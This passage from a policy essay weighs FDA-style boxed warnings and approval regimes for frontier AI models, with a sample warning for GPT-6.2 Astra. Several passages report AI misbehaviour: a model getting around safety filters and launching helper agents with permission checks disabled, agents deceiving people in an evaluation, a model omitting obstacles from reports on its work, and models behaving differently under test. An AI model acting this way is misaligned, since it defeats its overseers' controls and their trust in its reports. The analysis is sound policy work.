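The most substantial requirements govern what companies do, rather than what notices they display. All 12 laws require companies to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to crisis services. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion bot that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions, and a company can't satisfy that ban by adding a notice.

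Like a hospital alarm, a crisis referral will often appear when it isn't needed. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users it would correctly flag about 13 or 14 people and wrongly flag about 100, a positive predictive value of roughly 12%. This may well be acceptable, because an unnecessary referral does little harm and a missed one could lead to a death. A warning at the top of every conversation could not target users at risk in this way, because all 10,000 would see it.

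### Whether notices and disclaimers change what people do

Experiments suggest that a notice's wording and placement matter more than its presence. Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt about a particular answer in the first person, people were less likely to agree with it, and their own answers were more accurate. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

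Unlike doubt about a single answer, a general disclaimer gives people no reason to check any particular answer, and the evidence for it is less encouraging. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that left the answer implicit. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in images, first alone and then again after seeing advice from a language model. The changes made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. A disclaimer that reduces trust in every answer also leads people to reject correct ones, just as warnings about antidepressants put some patients off a treatment they needed.

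Telling people that AI wrote something may not reduce its influence on them either. Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some people saw it labelled as written by an AI, others saw it labelled as written by a human expert, and the rest saw no label. On average, the messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded them.

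This is a reason to doubt the state laws, but it doesn't test them. The participants read a single message about a policy, while a companion's user may talk with it for months. Most of these users probably already know that they are talking to software. The notice could still help a child or a confused person who doesn't. Researchers could use New York's law to find out whether it does, by comparing how long people talk before and after a reminder.

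#### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Warnings about possible errors were disappearing from chatbots' medical answers while legislators were adding notices about what a chatbot is. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. A recommendation to see a doctor was not enough.

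The share of AI answers to health questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025. For interpretations of medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1%. These figures count only statements that the model isn't a doctor, not advice to see one. Such advice could protect patients better, so the decline may be less harmful to them than it looks.

There is a reasonable case for dropping the disclaimers, because models became more accurate over the period and readers soon ignore a sentence that appears in a quarter of all answers regardless of risk. But the disclaimers that remained were more common in answers about mental health than in answers about emergencies or drug interactions, where mistakes are most dangerous. If developers had removed only the useless disclaimers, we would expect the opposite.

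Developers also have a commercial reason to remove caveats, since users find them annoying. In the Astra card, OpenAI counts it as an improvement that the model is less likely to add excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats. That is a sensible aim, but a test for excessive caveats penalises only over-warning. Unless a matching test penalises missing warnings, training will push the model towards fewer warnings, whereas lawsuits push drug companies towards more.

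### Too many warnings, too few, or the wrong ones

Whether frontier models carry too many warnings or too few depends on who is reading. For someone using a chatbot, the permanent line about mistakes is one warning too many because it carries almost no information. It appears with every answer, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%. Its positive predictive value is therefore the share of answers that are wrong, and reading it doesn't help the user tell which answers to check. The same user gets too few warnings about particular answers, such as one on combining two drugs, where the experiment with first-person doubt suggests that a warning would help.

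Leaving Astra's Critical rating out of the chat window is reasonable, even though the finding is alarming. Someone asking for help with a letter can do nothing about Astra's ability to attack networks, and a serious warning that people can't act on would lead them to ignore the next one.

Frontier AI models carry more warnings than specialists can easily read, but the important ones are usually included. OpenAI's recent system cards start with them, so a border around the Critical rating would probably add little for a reader who has opened the card. A border would add more to Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which starts with the gains in ability.

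Companies and public bodies that deploy a model are the worst served by today's warnings, mainly because they get the wrong warnings in the wrong places. They can choose another model, limit what it may do or add their own monitoring, much as a doctor can choose another drug or order blood tests. But the announcement they are most likely to read puts safety near the end, the full card is too long for most of them, and the EU's documentation for downstream companies does not have to start with the most serious risk.

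This judgement is based on how the documents look, which is weaker evidence than how people use them. A developer could find out fairly easily how many business customers open the system card before they buy, how far they read, and whether they then restrict the model. If hardly any customers open it, rearranging the first page will not help, and the warning will have to go in the contract or on the screen where the customer turns on the model.

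## How a boxed warning for a frontier AI model could work

Published proposals for AI labels differ in what they would label and who the labels are for. The three below don't specify when a model should get a top-tier warning, so that part of the design has to draw on drug labelling and on what developers already publish.

### Existing proposals

The MIT proposal is for labels on AI used in health care, which clinicians and hospitals would read. In the MIT News interview, Ghassemi says the label should state the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. Time matters because a model trained on records from the Covid-19 pandemic may reflect unusual medical practices. Place matters because models tend to perform worse outside the hospitals that supplied their data. A general-purpose model can do so many jobs that its label would also need lists of approved and unapproved uses. For example,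 a developer that has tested a model on hospital billing could disclose that the model overbills for certain conditions. A hospital should not then use that model to decide which patients see a specialist.

A list of tested uses suits a system built for a few fixed tasks, but it would help less with a frontier model, because customers keep finding uses that nobody tested. Ghassemi also expects labels to influence developers, because a company that has to disclose that its model was trained only on men's conversations might look for better data. If so, labels can be useful even when customers don't read them.

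The Washington Examiner piece is aimed at families and proposes a warning on every AI product. It calls for Congress to set one national rule so that companies can't take advantage of weaker state laws. A single rule makes sense for the format, since doctors recognise the FDA's box partly because it looks the same on every drug. But a warning that appears on every product can't help families choose between them.

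In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) studied a label for people who choose AI models at work. It imitates the EU's energy labels for appliances and covers how well a model performs and how many resources it uses. The researchers showed 16 people labels for two image-recognition models, then compared them with longer documents, including a research paper and a model card. The interviewees liked the labels' simplicity, and one compared using them to shopping for a washing machine. However, five of the interviewees had worked with at least one of the researchers, and the interviews recorded opinions, which may differ from how people choose models in practice.

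Unlike an energy label, a boxed warning has no grades. Buyers can compare fridges by their energy grades even though every fridge has a label, but a boxed warning helps them compare products only if some products don't have one. If every frontier model turns out to be dangerous enough for a boxed warning, the warning won't help buyers choose between them.

### The model or the product

A boxed warning for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, could describe either the model or the product. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's abilities are advanced enough that people could misuse them to launch wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons. Fable's safeguards often pass requests in these areas to a weaker model, while Mythos has looser limits.

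A label on the model would give both products the same box. This label would be easier to support with evidence, because developers run many of their tests for dangerous abilities with the safeguards off. It would also remain true if someone stole the model or found a way around its safeguards. But a publisher that uses Fable to edit manuscripts would see a bioweapons warning it couldn't act on, and a biology lab choosing between Fable and Mythos would see the same warning on both.

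A label on the product would show that difference, but two customers can have the same model with different safeguards. Security teams can apply for advanced cyber abilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and companies that build Fable into their own software have to set up the switch to weaker models themselves. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported at launch that Astra was available only for defensive tasks such as secure code review, and that trusted users would later get access to more complex work. Each product label therefore has to describe one set of permissions, and a customer who gains extra access should get a different label.

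Fable pairs a risky model with safeguards, much as the asthma inhalers paired a risky drug with a steroid. The inhalers lost their boxed warning after large trials, but no comparable trial supports Fable's safeguards. Anthropic judged that its protections for the previous version made the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons low but "still not negligible".

Safeguards against misuse do much less to control a model's own conduct. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and, very rarely, starting helper agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. RANE (2026) reports that in an AISI evaluation, agents running on the older Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions and tried to deceive real people. If a finding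 like this justified a boxed warning, Fable and Mythos would both need one.

On balance, it seems better to label the product, because that is what the customer is choosing, and to include one line giving the underlying model's danger level.

### Entry criteria

The FDA's three grounds for a boxed warning have rough equivalents for AI:

- The product carries a risk so grave that a company must weigh it before choosing the product over a less dangerous one.
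- The product can fail in a serious way that the company can prevent or limit, for instance by restricting its access to files or requiring human approval.
- The product, or some of its abilities, is safe to release only to vetted customers.

The FDA weighs a drug's risk against its benefit in an approved use. A frontier model has no approved use, so there is no single benefit to weigh against its risk. It is easier to ask what the customer would lose by choosing an alternative. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for most everyday work, so many customers could do without Fable's extra abilities. The FDA reasoned similarly about montelukast when it told doctors to try other hay fever treatments first.

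Preventable failures are the most promising subject for a boxed warning, because users can act on it. For example, a company can limit the damage from prompt injection by not letting an agent that reads email send money or delete records without human approval.

Restricted release is the easiest ground to check, since developers announce who can use their models. But the FDA decides whether a drug needs restrictions, while AI developers decide this for their own models. If restricting a model led to a boxed warning, a developer could avoid the warning by releasing the model to everyone, and an open-weight model would never get one on this ground. This ground works only if someone other than the developer decides which models need restrictions.

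Any of these rules also needs a definition of "grave". Large developers already have to use the definition in California's SB 53, which sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Few AI harms on that scale have been documented, so most boxes would warn of anticipated harm. Like the FDA's warnings about anticipated reactions, they should distinguish test results from harm that has occurred in the world.

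### Evidence and the final decision

Developers often act before confirming that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI's first warning about Astra, for example, meant only that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has passed its CB-1 weapons threshold, so it treats its recent models as if they had. This caution makes sense for safeguards, because an unnecessary safeguard mainly makes a model less convenient to use. An unnecessary boxed warning also makes people less likely to heed other boxed warnings, so it should require stronger evidence.

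That standard would be hard to meet, because tests become less useful as models improve. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range linked to one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Anthropic also plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening, since a good score may not mean that the design would work in a laboratory. If inconclusive results were enough to require a boxed warning, more models would get one as tests became too easy, but otherwise a dangerous model could go without a warning because nobody had a good test for it.

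The developer has the best access to the model and learns of a danger first, so it should draft the warning, but it shouldn't make the final decision. Mowshowitz thinks most of Anthropic's threshold decisions are good but describes the close ones as "a function of vibes", meaning that staff collect a lot of data and then judge by feel. Under Ghassemi's plan, developers and the organisations that deploy a model would write an initial label, and others would validate it before use. Interviewees in Fischer and colleagues' study disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves, but their trust in a label depended strongly on the credibility of its issuer.

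In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent auditors with access to confidential information. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest reflects the best current practice, and the highest could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. A boxed warning could state the assurance level behind its main finding, so that readers know how much the finding depends on the developer's word. Because auditors may be lenient with a company that pays them, Brundage and colleagues also want them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

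Government testers avoid the payment problem, and they can work quickly. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model that Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make downloadable by 27 July. The assessment describes the download release as still to come. A warning issued before that release could reach companies before they had their own copies.

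A boxed warning would have to be written quickly because models don't stay new for long. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 after 84 days and Fable 5.2 after another 69. The FDA and Merck took eight weeks to agree on the montelukast label, which would be most of Fable 5.1's time as the latest version. It might work for the developer to publish a provisional box at release, an independent tester to confirm or correct it within a few weeks, and a regulator to settle disputes. The regulator would need the power to refuse a box as well as to order one.

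### Where the warning goes

The system card is the natural place for a full warning that refers to the underlying tests, but many customers will look only at a product page. The page for Fable 5.2 describes the safeguards about halfway down, and explains what they guard against only in the questions at the end, after the benchmark scores and customer comments. Anthropic did better when it launched the first version of the model. The third paragraph of *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that without safeguards people could misuse the model's cybersecurity abilities to cause serious damage.

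Warnings about agents belong in the developer documentation and on the settings screen where a company connects the model to its email or files. The person at that screen is deciding what the model may do and can act on the warning immediately.

A boxed warning would work better if it were shown once, to the administrator who makes the model available to everyone else, than if it appeared in the menu where people pick a model. Regular users would probably soon stop noticing it there, and few of them control the model's permissions.

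For an open-weight model, the download page may be the developer's last chance to warn anyone. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, which summarises AISI's research, notes that the safeguards on such models are easy to bypass because no one controls access. A company that runs one for customers needs to know that it may have to add filters. Since people share copies elsewhere, the warning should also be in the documentation that comes with the files.

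### Expiry and removal

A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, but an AI product can change within days. Anthropic revised its card for Fable 5 two days after release, including its account of one set of safeguards, and later changed the biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's card less than four weeks after releasing the model. The appendix covers "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Such agents can do damage while nobody is watching, which is less of a worry with a chatbot that waits for each question.

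Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. This is sensible for a finding that a product is safe, but if warnings lapsed the same way, a developer could remove a box by changing the product slightly. It would be safer for a decision not to require a box to lapse after a major change, and for an existing box to stay until someone has tested the new version. A successor model would also carry its predecessor's box until someone had tested the successor.

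Boxes would then pile up, as they have on drugs, unless someone had to decide whether to keep each one. A rule could set a review date, perhaps 90 days after release, by which the tester must renew, rewrite or remove the box and publish the reasons. Good reasons for removal would include evidence that the first test overstated the danger, or an independent test showing that new safeguards work. The box on varenicline stayed for more than seven years while researchers gathered evidence. An AI model would probably be obsolete long before seven years had passed, and by then its unnecessary box might have been carried over to several successors.

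### Counting boxes under three rules

A rough count shows that the choice of entry rule matters a great deal. The table applies three possible rules to ten models from six developers, using SB 53's definition of grave harm. "Yes" means published evidence clearly meets the rule.

| Model | Any serious harm is possible | Developer declares a high risk level | Independent test confirms a grave risk with safeguards on |
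|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | Unclear | Not shown |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | Unclear | Not shown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Yes | Unclear | Not shown |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | Unclear | Arguable |
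| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Yes | Unclear | Arguable |
| **Clear cases** | **10** | **4** | **0** |

All ten models qualify for a boxed warning if any potential serious harm is enough, since any of them could give someone a fatally wrong answer about a drug dose. The Washington Examiner piece proposes roughly this rule.

Four models clearly qualify based on their developers' own statements. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity, and Anthropic explicitly acknowledges the harm people could do with the model behind Fable and Mythos. Other models probably qualify too. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a cyberattack benchmark and 82.6% on a protein design test, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and 79.1%. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known weapon, so it would be surprising if Opus 5.5 could not. There is less evidence about Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic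 rated its predecessor's alignment risk as very low, but that rating covers the model's own conduct, not what people might do with it.

The number also depends on where each company sets its danger levels. If only a company's highest level counted, the two GPT-6.2 models would qualify and Fable and Mythos would not, because Anthropic doesn't think they have reached CB-2. A more serious problem is that this rule penalises candour, since a developer that publishes no danger levels can never get a box.

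No model clearly meets the strictest rule, not even GPT-6.2 Astra, because the AI Security Institute ran its network test with the cyber safeguards off. Repeating the test with the safeguards on would supply the missing evidence. OpenAI's figures suggest that some risk remains, since the earlier GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting at least one forbidden answer (1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51). But a successful attack would take much more than one such answer, and OpenAI's monitoring might catch the person first.

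The open-weight models come closest to meeting the strictest rule. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched older closed models on certain cyber tasks and simulated networks. Because their safeguards are easy to bypass, testing them without safeguards fairly indicates what the public can do with them. It is debatable whether that ability is serious enough to qualify. If all three open-weight models qualified, the boxes would go to models that are weaker than Astra but easier to misuse. That would look odd to a buyer, but it may accurately reflect the remaining risk.

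#### What a box is worth when many models have one

Information theory gives a simple measure of this dilution. If a share *q* of models have a box, seeing one on a particular model provides

information = −log₂(*q*) bits

One bit of information halves a list of possibilities. If one model in 20 has a boxed warning, the box narrows 20 candidates to one, which is about 4.3 bits.

| Share of models with a box | Information from seeing one |
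|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4.3 bits |
| 2 in 10 (only the top level of each company's scale) | 2.3 bits |
| 35% (the share of US prescription drug labels in 2012) | 1.5 bits |
| 4 in 10 (clear cases under the developer's declaration) | 1.3 bits |
| Half | 1 bit |
| All | 0 bits |

The formula should not decide how many models get a box. It measures how surprising a box is, and a box given at random to one model in 20 would be just as surprising as an accurate one. The absence of a box also provides information, though very little if most models have none. Averaged over all models, boxing one in 20 provides 0.29 bits per model, while boxing half provides one bit, the maximum. Choosing the rate that maximizes this average would therefore mean boxing half of all models.

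Keeping boxed warnings rare is still useful because readers have limited time. A company that carefully investigates every boxed model can manage if one model in 20 has a box, but may give up if half do. The right share of models to box depends on how many are dangerous and how much work each warning creates, and the formula includes neither.

### A sample box

The draft below is an illustration, and no developer or regulator has issued it. It is for companies that want to connect GPT-6.2 Astra to their own systems and draws on findings from OpenAI and AISI.

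> **ILLUSTRATION ONLY**
>
> **WARNING: CYBERATTACK ABILITY AND INCOMPLETE REPORTS OF ITS OWN WORK**
>
> Product: GPT-6.2 Astra with access to tools
>
> - OpenAI rates this model Critical for cybersecurity, its highest level.
> - In a UK government test, it compromised a simulated company network in 12 of 12 runs. Its cyber safeguards were off and no security team was watching.
> - It is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work.
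>
> **Before connecting it to your systems:**
>
> - Consider whether a less capable model would do the job.
> - Give it only the accounts and files that the task requires.
> - Require a person's approval before it deletes data, sends data outside the company or changes security settings.
> - Check its work against system logs as well as its own report.
>
> Review due: 15 February 2027, or after any major change. Details: system card and AISI report.

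The box follows the FDA's format and stays within 20 lines at ordinary page width. It states the conditions of AISI's test next to the result because readers could otherwise mistake 12 out of 12 for a forecast about the public product. The instructions are reasonable because they are ordinary security practice, but they don't come from a trial of what prevents harm with this model.

The draft leaves out OpenAI's High ratings for biology and AI self-improvement because a company can't do much about either when it connects the model to its files. Some readers would consider this omission as bad as leaving suicide out of the montelukast summary. A version for biology laboratories would need different contents.

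The strictest of the three rules would not allow this box. It fits the FDA's ground for preventable harm better, because each instruction gives the company some control over what the model can do. The box doesn't help companies that don't use Astra but might face attackers who do. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to reassess their resilience now, but a product label can't reach organisations that never buy the product.

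### If every frontier model qualifies

Critics could fairly object that a box reserved for a few models won't stay rare. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, developers can't easily build a strong general model without it. AISI also found that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. With that lag, the skills that made GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026 would be available to download between January and April 2027, although AISI's caveat about the latest jumps also applies here.

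If a regulator kept the box rare by giving it only to the most dangerous 5% of models, a model would lose its box whenever enough worse ones appeared, even though it had not become any safer. Customers might reasonably conclude from the removal that it had.

A box that appears on every model can still instruct people, even if it doesn't help them choose between models. A doctor who has decided to prescribe an opioid still needs to know that sedatives make it more dangerous, although every opioid has a similar box. Similarly, a company that lets an agent read its email should limit what the agent can do, whichever model it runs on. A universal box has zero bits under the formula because the calculation includes only whether the box is there, not the text inside it.

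This reply is correct, but it supports good instructions more than it supports a box. Doctors barely increased their monitoring when the FDA asked them to, so an instruction that applies to every model may work better as a default setting. For example, an agent could be blocked from deleting files until an administrator allows it. This would resemble the hard stops in prescribing software, which prevented doctors from ignoring the most severe alerts.

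Even if every model had a box, the boxes could help buyers choose if their contents differed. Suppose all ten models had a box, with headings about cyberattacks on five and about unreliable agents on the other five. The border wouldn't help a buyer choose between them, but the heading would provide one bit of information, much as the grade on a fridge does. However, buyers may be less likely to read the heading when every model has the same border. Developers could instead put the shared instructions in default settings and standard documentation, and reserve the box for products with an unusual risk that their safeguards don't remove.

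## What a warning label cannot do for frontier AI risks

A boxed warning works when the person who reads it can prevent the harm and wants to, like a doctor reading the warning on warfarin. An attacker using an AI model wants to cause harm, and the victims may never see the label.

A warning label can protect third parties if its reader wants to avoid harming them. Testosterone gel has a boxed warning because children developed early signs of puberty after touching skin where an adult had applied it. The men who use the gel can wash their hands and cover the skin, and nearly all of them will want to. A label fails when its reader is indifferent to the harm or intends it. Opioid boxes warn of abuse, but the United States relies on the law to stop people selling pills on the street. It licenses prescribers and pharmacies, and makes unauthorised sale a crime.

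Suppose a million people use a model and ten of them want to attack a hospital's network. If a severe warning persuades 200,000 cautious people to use something else, all ten attackers are still using the model.

### Which risks a reader can reduce

| Risk | What a warned reader could do | Evidence that a warning helps |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance on wrong answers | Check the answer | Mixed: doubt about a particular answer helped in one experiment, but a general disclaimer generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad |
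| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Use it less, or ask a parent or friend for help | No direct evidence |
| Unsafe use of agents | Limit access and require human approval | No direct evidence, though the precautions are ordinary security practice |
| Deliberate misuse | Little, unless the reader controls other people's access | No direct evidence |
| Loss of control of a model | Restrict the model, but only on the reader's own systems | No direct evidence |

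A warning label may do little to prevent emotional dependence on chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a four-week trial with 981 people, found that participants who chose to use a chatbot more also reported more loneliness and dependence. The trial didn't test warnings, and the link may exist because lonely people use chatbots more. But if dependence builds up over weeks, a label at sign-up comes too early, and users may be least willing to follow a warning once they have become dependent. A parent who reads the label might be more willing to act on it.

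A warning label can help prevent deliberate misuse only when the person who would misuse the model gets access through an organisation that wants to stop them. For example, a university that gives its biology students access to Claude Mythos doesn't want any of them to make a weapon, so a warning could lead it to check who has an account.

A customer can also reduce some loss-of-control risk by keeping an agent away from important systems. But developers run new models internally before release. If a model evaded its developer's controls at that stage, there would be no label yet and no customer to warn.

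### How a severe warning could backfire

A warning about a dangerous ability also advertises it. Bushman and Stack (1996), in *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit*, found that warning labels made people more interested in violent television programmes, while labels that only described the content did not. There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI. Attackers can already learn a lot from launch announcements and test scores, so a boxed warning might add little, although it would save them some searching.

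The same words could attract legitimate buyers. A security company looking for flaws in its own software might treat "Critical for cybersecurity" as a recommendation. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter regulation in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using frightening scenarios as marketing, or of seeking rules that would protect its dominance. That prediction isn't evidence that warnings increase sales, but a developer could check whether they do by testing two versions of a product page.

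A more practical concern is blame, because drug warnings partly serve to shift responsibility. In most US states, a drug company meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. This makes some sense when the doctor has years of training and knows the patient. A small firm that connects an AI agent to its email has neither advantage, but after an accident the developer could still cite the boxed warning to argue that the firm had accepted the risk.

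Under a widely cited principle of American product liability law, a warning does not replace a reasonably safe design. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) accepts that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from state liability claims. A law requiring boxed warnings could include the same provision.

A developer might also warn about a risk instead of fixing it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied a related problem with disclosing conflicts of interest. People estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this conflict exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate.

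A developer that has published a grave warning might similarly feel less obliged to improve its safeguards, but an experiment with coins is weak evidence about large companies. OpenAI tightened its internal security when Astra approached the Critical level because its own framework required it to. This suggests that a boxed warning is less likely to replace a fix when the developer must also act on the finding behind the warning.

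### What approval would add, and where it fits badly

The FDA can do much more than require warnings. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes its core method as approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a company to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Drug labels depend on this process, because their contents come largely from the required trials and the FDA reviews the wording before approval, when it has the most influence over the company. An AI label would be weaker than a drug label if no regulator could require tests or block a release.

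Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation would suit frontier AI in its present form, partly because it's unclear what the regulator would approve. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so the FDA can combine their experiences. A customer can train an AI model further or embed it in software that gives it new tools, and either change can alter the risk. Regulators would have to decide when a modified model counts as new and which old test results still apply to it.

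Measuring the risk is harder still. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have standard ways to measure it, but nobody can list all the gravest harms from AI or confidently assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests with the stress tests that banks and mortgage companies ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They add that training may teach a model to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Under the rule European regulators use for unseen drug reactions, showing that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks would take about three million flawless tasks.

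Approval before sale may also come too late. A drug that fails in trials and sits on a shelf endangers few people, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. Regulators might therefore need to approve large training runs, not just releases, which would require them to know what is happening inside companies. Carpenter and Ezell point out that US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners and that nothing similar exists for AI. The FDA struggles to check on companies after approval. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further.

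The same paper gives reasons for optimism. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. Drug companies have a strong incentive to stay on good terms with the regulator, because they make most of their profit from new products that need approval. AI developers replace their models within months, so they would need a regulator's goodwill even more often.

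The FDA's powers also grew in stages. In 1906 the government could act against most drugs only after they were on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and from 1962 manufacturers had to prove that a drug worked. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think regulators could learn how to run a later approval system from lighter rules on registration and reporting. They admit that a catastrophe could happen while the regulators are still learning.

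Some of the concerns raised in 2024 have since eased. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so at least one outside body now gets early access to some models. But the institute had only a few days and could not stop the release. Enforcement has arguably become harder, because open-weight models follow closed ones within months and a national regulator can't recall copies already downloaded.

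#### A more favourable reading

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, is more enthusiastic about the FDA model. Its *Safe before sale* (2023), based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, compares general-purpose AI models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category. It concludes that the models are at least as complex, are more novel, and could be just as dangerous. A failure could also spread much further than a fault in one device, because so many businesses build on the same few models.

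The institute recommends requiring approval before a model reaches the market, with compulsory third-party audits. It also wants regulators to approve particular uses where the stakes are high. When reviewing a particular use, such as a hospital's plan to sort patients with a model, regulators could weigh a specific benefit against the risk.

The institute also sees drawbacks. Compliance costs could favour large companies, regulators might rely too much on the industry's experts, and the FDA's methods suit products with narrow uses. The institute acknowledges that models of AI risk are poor or don't exist, which is close to Carpenter and Ezell's main objection.

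The two groups differ mostly in what they conclude from this uncertainty. The Ada Lovelace Institute starts from how bad the harm could be and wants developers to prove that their models are safe enough. Carpenter and Ezell start from what regulators can measure and enforce. If nobody can yet measure the worst risks, putting the full burden of proof on developers could block every frontier model, while putting it on the regulator could block none. A workable approval rule would need a standard between these, such as passing a fixed set of tests with the safeguards on, and would inevitably miss some dangers.

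### Restricting who can use a product

The FDA can go further than a label without banning a drug by requiring a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme for that drug. Congress gave it this power in 2007 for drugs whose benefits outweigh their risks only with extra precautions. Some programmes just provide information to patients or doctors. Stricter ones require doctors to complete training, pharmacies to obtain certification, or patients to have tests before they receive the drug. A few dozen programmes are in force, far fewer than there are boxed warnings.

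Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, has one of the strictest drug safety programmes. Doctors, pharmacies and patients must all enrol in a system called iPLEDGE, and a pharmacy can't supply the drug to a patient who could become pregnant without a recorded negative pregnancy test. Unlike the drug's boxed warning, this is a hard stop, but exposed pregnancies still occur because a patient can become pregnant after testing negative. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure in an integrated health care system* (Shin et al., 2011) found no significant drop in exposed pregnancies compared with an earlier, looser programme.

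These controls can also keep patients from useful drugs. In 2025 the FDA ended the programme for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can dangerously lower white blood cell counts, but kept the boxed warning. The agency had decided that the programme was no longer necessary and expected that ending it would make the drug easier to get.

Anthropic's closest counterpart to a REMS was its release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Epoch AI, an independent research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but was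 unsure how much the model improved on existing ways of finding them.

Unlike a label, a restricted release helps with the third-party problem, because fewer people can misuse the model and defenders gain time to protect people who will never use it. But nobody knows how many attacks this release prevented, and the protection lasts only until another developer releases a similar model.

A drug company needs the FDA's agreement to relax a REMS, but Anthropic chose both the recipients and the rules for its own restriction. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. That decision may have been sound, but no regulator had to approve it.

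A full AI version of a REMS could do more than vet customers. For example, an administrator might have to complete security training before letting an agent delete files without approval, and the developer might check the agent's logs for unsafe use. Such a programme would suit large companies better than individuals, who would have good reason to object to a developer reading their logs.

### Mandatory testing and the power to block a release

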